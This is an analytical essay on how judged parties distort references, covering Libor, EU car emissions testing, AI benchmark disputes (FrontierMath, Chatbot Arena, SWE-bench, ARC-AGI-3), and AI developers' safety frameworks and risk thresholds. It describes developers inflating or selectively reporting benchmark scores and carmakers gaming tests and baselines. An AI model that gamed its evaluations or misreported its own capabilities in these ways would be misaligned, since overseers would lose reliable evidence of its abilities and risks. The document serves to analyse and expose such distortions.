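A British jury convicted Tom Hayes in 2015 of conspiring to manipulate Libor, and another convicted Carlo Palombo in 2019 over Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro. Hayes received 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11, and Palombo received four. In 2022 an American appeal court reversed the convictions of two other former traders in a Libor case, which led a review commission to send the British cases back to the courts. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed Hayes's and Palombo's convictions in July 2025, in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

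Hayes admitted asking colleagues for submissions that would help his trades, but said he had only wanted them to choose within the range of rates at which the bank could really have borrowed. The judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission could not be genuine or honest if the bank had given any thought to its commercial advantage, which left the jury almost nothing to decide.

The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. Working out a borrowing rate required a subjective assessment of several sources, so the answer was an opinion, and usually more than one figure was defensible. A submission was false only if it did not reflect what the submitter really believed, and the jury had to decide that as a question of fact. The court overturned Hayes's conviction because his trial was unfair, but it did not find that his conduct was innocent. It said there was "ample evidence" on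 which a properly directed jury could have convicted him. The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted the two men, said that a retrial would not be in the public interest, according to IFR.

The ruling matters to anyone who lets an interested party supply a reference, because it distinguishes bias from falsehood. Suppose a bank could honestly submit any rate from 2.04% to 2.08%. If it always chooses the end that suits its traders, it biases the benchmark, even though every submission may be an honest opinion. A law against false statements would not stop this, and to enforce it investigators would have to prove what someone believed. A rule can remove the choice, for example by requiring the bank to submit the average of the day's actual loans.

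### European car emissions

The banks on Libor's panel could push the rate up or down on any given day. European carmakers first had reason to understate their cars' CO2 emissions, and later had reason to overstate them.

Until 2017, new types of car took a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, accelerated gently and averaged about 34 kilometres an hour. Carmakers paid for the tests and could choose which national authority approved their cars for sale throughout the European Union. The rules also let them test in a warm room, which helps the engine, and declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

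The gap between cars' fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road grew over time. A gentle test will understate consumption, but that alone would produce a fairly steady gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with the fuel use that drivers and company fleets had recorded. On average, cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. The drivers were not a random sample, but this could explain the trend only if their habits had become much more wasteful relative to other people's.

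The official average for new cars' carbon dioxide emissions fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 119 over the same years, or 30%. Adding the gap between laboratory and road emissions to both figures gives about 184 and 165 grams, a fall of 10%. Two-thirds of the reported improvement therefore did not occur on the road. Carmakers had strong reasons to improve the laboratory figure in particular, because governments based car taxes on it and the European Union had set binding limits for each manufacturer's fleet. Most of what they did was probably legal. Volkswagen's separate use of software that recognised a test and cut nitrogen oxide emissions only while it lasted was illegal.

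A more demanding laboratory test, WLTP, began to replace the old one in 2017. Carmakers still had to meet the existing limit, an average of 95 grams by 2021, under the old test. But the European Commission proposed to set the 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level under the new test. This gave carmakers a new incentive to show higher emissions in the new test during the transition, because a higher starting level would make their later targets easier to meet.

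In July 2018 the Commission reported evidence that carmakers were taking advantage of this. The values they declared under the new test were on average 4.5% higher than the values they measured, and in some cases 13% higher. Some companies also appeared to have tested cars with the battery run down, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge it, or to have switched off the function that stops the engine when the car stands still.

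The effect on the targets is easy to calculate. Let m be the honest level in 2021 and i the share by which carmakers inflate it. A required cut of 15% then gives a target of

0.85 × (1 + i) × m.

With i at 4.5%, the target is 0.888m, a real cut of about 11%, but with i at 13% it is 0.96m, a real cut of only 4%. A company could then meet most of its obligation just by declaring honest figures later.

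A carmaker might have an innocent reason to declare a high value: cars from the production line vary, and the company could get into trouble if a later check found emissions above the declared level. This could explain a safety margin, but not why anyone would start a test with a flat battery. The European Union didn't need to settle each company's motive to fix the problem. Its 2019 law bases the starting point on the measured values for 2020 instead of the declared ones, which removes the gain from simply declaring a high number. A flat battery raises the measured value as well, so testers also need strict rules for preparing the cars.

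The same danger exists wherever a rule requires a percentage improvement on a baseline that the judged party reports. A law that required AI developers to halve their models' rate of some failure would reward developers for reporting a high rate in the first year.

Since 2021, new cars in the European Union have had to carry a device that records fuel consumption and distance, which gives the EU a reference that does not depend on a laboratory. In its first report on the data, in March 2024, the Commission found that petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel on the road than in the official test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as in their official figures, mainly because people drove them on electricity much less than the test assumed.

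If fuel use is recorded on every journey, software cannot detect when a car is being tested. But carmakers, the party being judged, still build the devices and transmit many of the readings, and owners can refuse to share theirs. Inspectors can also read the devices directly at regular roadworthiness checks, and anyone can compare the recorded total with the fuel put in the tank. Consumption on the road also depends on the driver, so these data are better for checking whether the gap is growing across thousands of cars than for judging a single model.

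### What the famous failures leave out

Libor and the car tests became well known because they went wrong. Such cases can show how a judged party distorts a reference, but not how often this happens. Suppose 1,000 industries let the companies being judged supply the reference, and 20 of them have a scandal. Every scandal would involve a conflict of interest, but 98% of the industries with that conflict would have had no scandal. Companies in some of those 980 industries might also have distorted the reference without anyone noticing, so even a complete list of scandals would not give the true rate of distortion.

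A scandal also doesn't show what would have happened under another arrangement. Banks understated their borrowing costs during a financial crisis, when hardly anyone was making the loans in question. Even an independent body would have struggled to estimate those costs, so it is hard to say how much of the error in Libor came from the banks' interests and how much from the lack of a market.

The studies of Gujarat and of bond ratings do have a comparison. In Gujarat, the control plants show what auditors would have reported under the unchanged system, and the readings include honest reports as well as false ones. The bond study follows ordinary ratings, most of which never caused trouble, and finds a much subtler effect. A rise of a fifth of a category would hardly have made the news, and economists still disagree about whether it was a distortion. Together, the two studies suggest that the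 effects of payment by the judged party can range from a slight shift in results to a corrupted system.

These cases are also not a random sample of industries. The regulator, the auditors and the plants in Gujarat all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, so a reform there had more to correct than it would in a system that already worked fairly well.

Both studies also concern payment and the choice of judge. The legal limits in Gujarat were the same for treatment and control plants, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the plants had helped write them. The closest thing to a controlled test of that question is the Commission's comparison of the values carmakers declared with the values they had measured for the same cars.

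## What happened to AI benchmarks that developers paid for or tested on in private?

Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, are the closest thing AI has to an emissions test. Developers have been involved with several of the best-known ones. OpenAI paid for one and selected the questions for another. Meta practised on a third in private, and in September 2026 OpenAI publicised the higher of two scores from a fourth.

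### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem would typically take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them for Epoch AI, which introduced the benchmark in November 2024. At that time, existing models solved no more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this was how OpenAI's involvement became public.

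A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. For those, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch may test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with others. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch requested this permission before the November launch but got it only in time for the o3 announcement.

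The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch apologised and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they agreed to take part.

OpenAI also promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can run each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep whichever changes raise the score. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Meyer reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (2025) that Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of staging the announcement to make o3 look closer to human-level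 AI than it was.

OpenAI held several of the five points of control. It paid for the benchmark, could decide when the public learned of its role, and controlled access to the questions, which no other developer could see. It also ran the December test itself, so it chose the conditions and decided which result to announce. Epoch kept the right to test the model later and publish whatever it found.

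Epoch used that right on 18 April 2025, as Crouse recounts in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). The version of o3 that OpenAI had just released scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI had not exactly lied. Its research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let it use much more computing power than usual on each question. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

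Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power, or the difference may come from the questions, since OpenAI tested on an early set of 180 problems and Epoch on a later set of 290. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if o3's true success rate were 10%, its score on 180 randomly chosen problems would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points. But the early set may have been easier.

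OpenAI's headline score was therefore about two and a half times what customers could expect from the model they got. Nobody has shown that access to the solutions contributed to that score. Such a large gap seems unusual. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' own scores were close to the ones it measured itself. This is some evidence that exaggeration isn't widespread, at least on a test that others can easily repeat.

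### Did access to the solutions help?

Researchers can use the holdout set to look directly for an effect of access. If OpenAI's models had benefited from the solutions, they should score higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the holdout problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems whose solutions Epoch held back |
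|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 private problems) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4, the hardest (48 private problems) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. An older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once. Five of those were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. But the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-back problems to 25 points in favour of the others, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of 10 points.

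xAI's experience also suggests that paying Epoch doesn't buy a good score. The company paid Epoch to evaluate its model Grok 4 and provided computing credits, and Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4.

The evidence on access became much stronger in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4. Interpreting that score requires knowing who could see the problems. OpenAI had commissioned harder problems from Epoch after the original 300. Before June 2026, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely.

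Epoch AI then revised the benchmark, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of all the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private ones. The page says OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of the benchmark but gives no new breakdown.

Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 problems out of 41. Assuming the revision didn't give OpenAI access to any more problems, at least 13 of the remaining 41 were still unknown to OpenAI, even if all seven removed problems came from Epoch's 20. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 of those 13, or 92%. Memorised solutions therefore can't account for its score, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see most of the tier.

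The same calculation would have been much less reassuring at a lower score. A model that solved 28 problems out of 41 might have solved exactly the ones its developer had seen, so readers would need separate scores for the problems the developer had seen and those it hadn't. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. By then, no one had shown that FrontierMath's sponsor had distorted this tier, the benchmark's hardest.

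### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the prompts and their votes determine the ranking, so no developer supplied the questions or the criterion. But some developers could test many versions of a model in private and then choose which one to release.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this private testing in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million votes with other data on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To track the private versions, they collected thousands of anonymous comparisons in early 2025 and used the models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025 alone, shortly before the release of Llama 4. They counted 10 from Google between January and March, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16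 on a separate leaderboard for images.

Singh and colleagues then tested the effect. They submitted two copies of a small model without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two versions of a larger model that differed slightly in their strengths. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The first result helps estimate how much luck alone can add to a score. Each copy's score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good and had each received about as many votes as those copies, the selection formula given earlier implies that the top scorer would have been rated about 22 points too high on average. On Arena's scale, a model with a 22-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between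 them, compared with 50% for evenly matched models. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded part of the ranking.

Larger gains require variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives two different results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Part of such a gain is real improvement, but the gain would still be unfair to a competitor that didn't know it could test more than one variant.

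Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. They showed that selection was possible and that it can change rankings, but not that it inflated any particular Meta score.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. These questions are useful for practice because some are asked again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

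To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. As the proportion of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On MMLU, a general exam, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data did not make the model better overall.

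GPT-4o, rather than people, judged those answers, and judge models have their own biases. The experiment also can't show that OpenAI or Google trained on their Arena data in this way. Such training isn't always cheating, since a model trained on real questions may become more useful to the people who ask them. But Arena's visitors ask unusually many programming questions and puzzles, so a developer that trained a model for this audience could raise the model's ranking without making it more useful to a hospital or a law firm.

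The critics have a conflict of interest too. Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, which develops models that compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than they expected. Their conflict of interest is a reason to check their estimates and recommendations carefully, but less of a reason to doubt that private testing happened, since Arena confirmed it.

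Arena defended the practice in a published reply. It argued that testing before release helps developers find out which version people prefer, and that the leaderboard shows a score only for a model that the developer goes on to release. It also argued that the effect of selection disappears as new votes come in. This is correct if many new votes arrive. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and then collects 9,000 more, only about a quarter of a 22-point gain due to luck remains. But most of the gain may remain in the first days after a launch, when the press is writing about the ranking.

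Arena promised to state openly that developers may test several variants. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by limiting private variants and publishing every score permanently.

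Arena had already tightened its rules once that month because of Meta. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Arena for one model, Maverick. It had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it did not release. When Arena tested the released version, it came 32nd. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results. Here the advertised rank clearly did overstate the product, but this was because Meta had swapped one model for another. A simple rule can prevent this by requiring the tested model to be the one people can use.

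Arena's finances have since changed. It began as an academic project, became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million from investors. That September it started selling evaluations to businesses and model developers, and by January 2026 it reported annualized sales of over $30 million. Some of the companies it ranks can therefore also be its customers. Developers could already influence the ranking by testing privately and choosing which variant to publish, and payment now gives them a third source of influence. No one has shown that paying customers rank higher, but Arena, like a rating agency, has to weigh its reputation against income from large clients.

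### SWE-bench

An AI developer decided which tasks in SWE-bench were fair. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. A model passes a task if its repair passes the tests that the software's programmers wrote for their own repair. Academic researchers published the benchmark in 2023, but some tasks were impossible to solve from the description alone.

In August 2024, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to improve the benchmark. OpenAI hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 tasks and published 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score on the new set was 33.2%, about twice its score on the original. OpenAI's rivals accepted the set, and for more than a year it was the usual way to compare coding models.

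In August 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on the set, just above the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported two days earlier for Claude Opus 4.1. But OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 tasks because it had not validated them on its own systems. GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 to stay ahead on the full set. If it had failed them all, its score would have been about 71%. OpenAI disclosed the omission, but outsiders could not tell from the announcement how GPT-5 would have done on those tasks.

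In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using the set and advised others to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, in which Meta holds a 49% stake. In July, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro too.

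This could be capture, since OpenAI had earlier declared the tasks sound and rejected many of them when the highest published score, 80.9%, belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Still, OpenAI's reasons hold up fairly well. If 59.4% of 138 tasks were faulty, that is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, so the best models had almost no room left for legitimate improvement. A higher score might even be a bad sign, because a model can pass a faulty test by reproducing the original fix from memory.

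The tasks are public, so competitors can check OpenAI's audit. Epoch also rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026. Its rating came half a year after the audit and may have drawn on it, but Epoch had no coding model to promote. The withdrawal therefore looks more like competent maintenance than capture.

The audit was still one-sided. OpenAI examined only tasks that models often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but would have missed most of those that were too lenient. A developer has more reason to look for tests that are too strict, because they lower its score, while lenient tests raise it. To learn how accurate the benchmark was overall, someone would have to audit a random sample of the 500 tasks.

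OpenAI had more control over the criterion here than in any of the other cases, and it also paid for the checking in 2024. The GPT-5 announcement made a flattering comparison possible, but it didn't establish that the score was inflated. The two withdrawals didn't inflate any scores, but they made progress harder to follow. The table of coding results in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes neither version of SWE-bench, so readers can't use it to compare Astra with older models on the tests that OpenAI once recommended. The table includes a test of database work that OpenAI built, on which Astra came first. To OpenAI's credit, the announcement also lists some tests on which Astra lost to Anthropic's models.

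### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number members of the public needed. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

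The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. Under it, the model has to write down anything it wants to remember in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit in its memory. ARC Prize ran the tests with both harnesses.

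Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than in the first harness at the maximum setting. The second harness also cost less, at $18,817 for the best run, compared with $26,098 for the first.

ARC Prize originally banned custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the software around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

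In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official rules. OpenAI responded with *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two memory features that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI presented this as proof that it could keep up with Anthropic. ARC Prize's testing policy now covers both kinds of harness, and the foundation will report both results.

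OpenAI had a reasonable case, since any customer who builds software on its models can use its memory features, which are not specific to one game. The second score is the better guide to what the complete product can do. But finding out which company has the better model requires testing them all under the same conditions, and ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison.

OpenAI publicised a score of 99.9% for Astra. The figure appeared in the opening paragraphs of its announcement and again in a table, next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI mentioned only in a footnote that Astra had used different settings, even though it had argued in July that these settings could triple a score.

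| Model | Standard harness, private games | Harness with more memory or other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Cleared every level (Nvidia's harness) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (private games) |

In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Opus 5 by almost 70 points, but when both models run in the same harness the lead is 32.5 points, so more than half of the apparent lead comes from the change of harness. TNW admits that its own coverage repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% without a caveat. TNW also reports the result for Opus 5 in the table's last column, where software from the chip company Nvidia took that model from 30.2% to clearing every level. Nvidia's harness differs from OpenAI's, so the two results in that column don't show which model is better.

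Both of Astra's scores are real measurements, so the inflation is in the comparison. OpenAI had some influence over the criterion because it designed part of the second harness, and it controlled what its own announcement emphasised. It did not control what ARC Prize published, and the foundation released both scores and the full results on launch day, so readers could find the problem quickly. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence. The foundation accepts donations from AI laboratories but says they have no influence on its testing. Its handling of Astra is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

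OpenAI's table also shows only the best of several runs for each model, the highest score at any reasoning setting. This made little difference for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Its six scores in the second harness average 98.3%, so choosing the best added 1.6 points.

Other figures in the announcement changed after it was published. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found five altered results. The FrontierMath score of a competing model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. On a set of 41 problems, the initial drop amounts to four problems. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

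Not every revision helped OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. To Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who spoke to Fortune, the changes looked like a case of rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improved. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI disagreed, telling Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and its settings are still changing. He suggested that companies should have to say what they changed when they revise a published score.

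## Who decides when an AI model counts as dangerous?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are their rules on dangerous capabilities, and use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer names a capability that could cause great harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, designs tests to check whether a model has reached it, judges the results and chooses the response. A disputed benchmark score can mislead customers, but it rarely determines which safeguards a model needs.

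The developer can consult outsiders at every step, but it usually makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

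### One threshold, step by step

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a threshold for automated AI research. If models speed up AI research, other dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is the likely reason.

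A dramatic acceleration means that capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect. They must also improve twice as fast as they did during the fastest period of progress that spanned at least three model generations and came before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic can count a pace that it expects but hasn't yet observed. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

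In Anthropic's example, AI would have to triple the pace of work on algorithms to double the overall rate of progress. In a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of gains into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

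No standard test determines whether an AI model is dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and began to argue case by case that a model was far enough below a threshold. By February 2026 most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of the staff could still disagree (at 95% confidence). A larger survey would narrow that range, but everyone surveyed would still work for the company being evaluated. In February 2026 Anthropic itself described such assessments as "more subjective than we would like".

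In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents. Anthropic based the conclusion in the filing on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

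Both verdicts can be correct, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But outsiders can check only the first, by testing the model once it is released, because the second depends on Anthropic's expectations about models that don't exist yet.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when it crosses the threshold. Anthropic has promised to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, look for dangerous tendencies in its models, and work on much stronger security. It must also get an outside review of some of its Risk Reports, which regularly assess the dangers from its models. The review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold, so it is unclear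 whether a declaration about future models is enough to trigger the review.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to explain

Under the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies how to govern AI. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026.

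Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and can do less safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry should do.

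Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have the risks under control. In the first case it will wait only as long as it has a significant lead, and in the second only until its own protections are as good as its competitors'. Both commitments depend on knowledge of rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. When it doesn't know, it is free to continue or to pause, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances other than these two.

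The change angered people who had understood the old policy as binding. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who describes version 3 as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Defenders reply that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the company had still made a promise, and outsiders could have relied on the old wording, which was quite different from a pledge to pause only if others did the same.

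OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

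As with Anthropic, the reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability does less good once people can get it elsewhere. But the last condition is weak if the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 20%. OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be more protective, so the public would depend on OpenAI's own judgement that the change added little risk.

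In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that partly dated from 2023. It was also unclear who would apply them. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. By November the company had begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage.

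### When each release raises the baseline

Comparing a model with its rivals can also affect whether the model itself counts as dangerous. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from models already on the market. If each of its next five releases adds exactly 10%, all five pass. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so together they raise the risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

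| Release | Added risk compared with the previous release | Added risk compared with the original level | Verdict if the original level stays the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | Pass |
| 2 | 10% | 21% | Fail |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | Fail |
| 4 | 10% | 46% | Fail |
| 5 | 10% | 61% | Fail |

After eight such releases, the risk would have more than doubled. The releases could come from five different companies, each truthfully reporting that it made little difference.

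The comparison can fail completely when models are interchangeable. If five companies each sell a model that would help a terrorist equally well, and one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so each company's added risk is zero. Yet the terrorist would have no such help if none of the five models existed. The comparison correctly shows that one withdrawal would not help, but it does not show whether the industry's products are acceptably safe.

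Some thresholds avoid the problem by using a baseline that later model releases don't change. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a team that has its new model with a team in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI's April 2025 framework measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, and any speedup in AI research against the pace of 2024.

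Anthropic's policy also uses a moving baseline elsewhere. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high, it may justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", meaning an argument that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The policy offers some protection against the 61% problem because Anthropic must also describe the absolute risk and compare its safeguards with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public benefit, must approve. These requirements make the growing total risk visible but don't limit it. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is harder to meet once other models can do the same.

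Under its reporting rules, Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. It publishes a separate risk analysis for a newly released model if the model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. A series of small improvements might never trigger this, although Anthropic still has to publish a full Risk Report every three to six months.

Some comparisons with older models are sound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model, concludes that it does not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. A model that is no more dangerous than one Anthropic has properly assessed doesn't raise the baseline. Comparison becomes a problem when a new model is accepted because it is only slightly more dangerous than an older one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk "very low",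 though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Without a number, readers can't tell how many such increases would still count as very low.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures relevant to its research threshold. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

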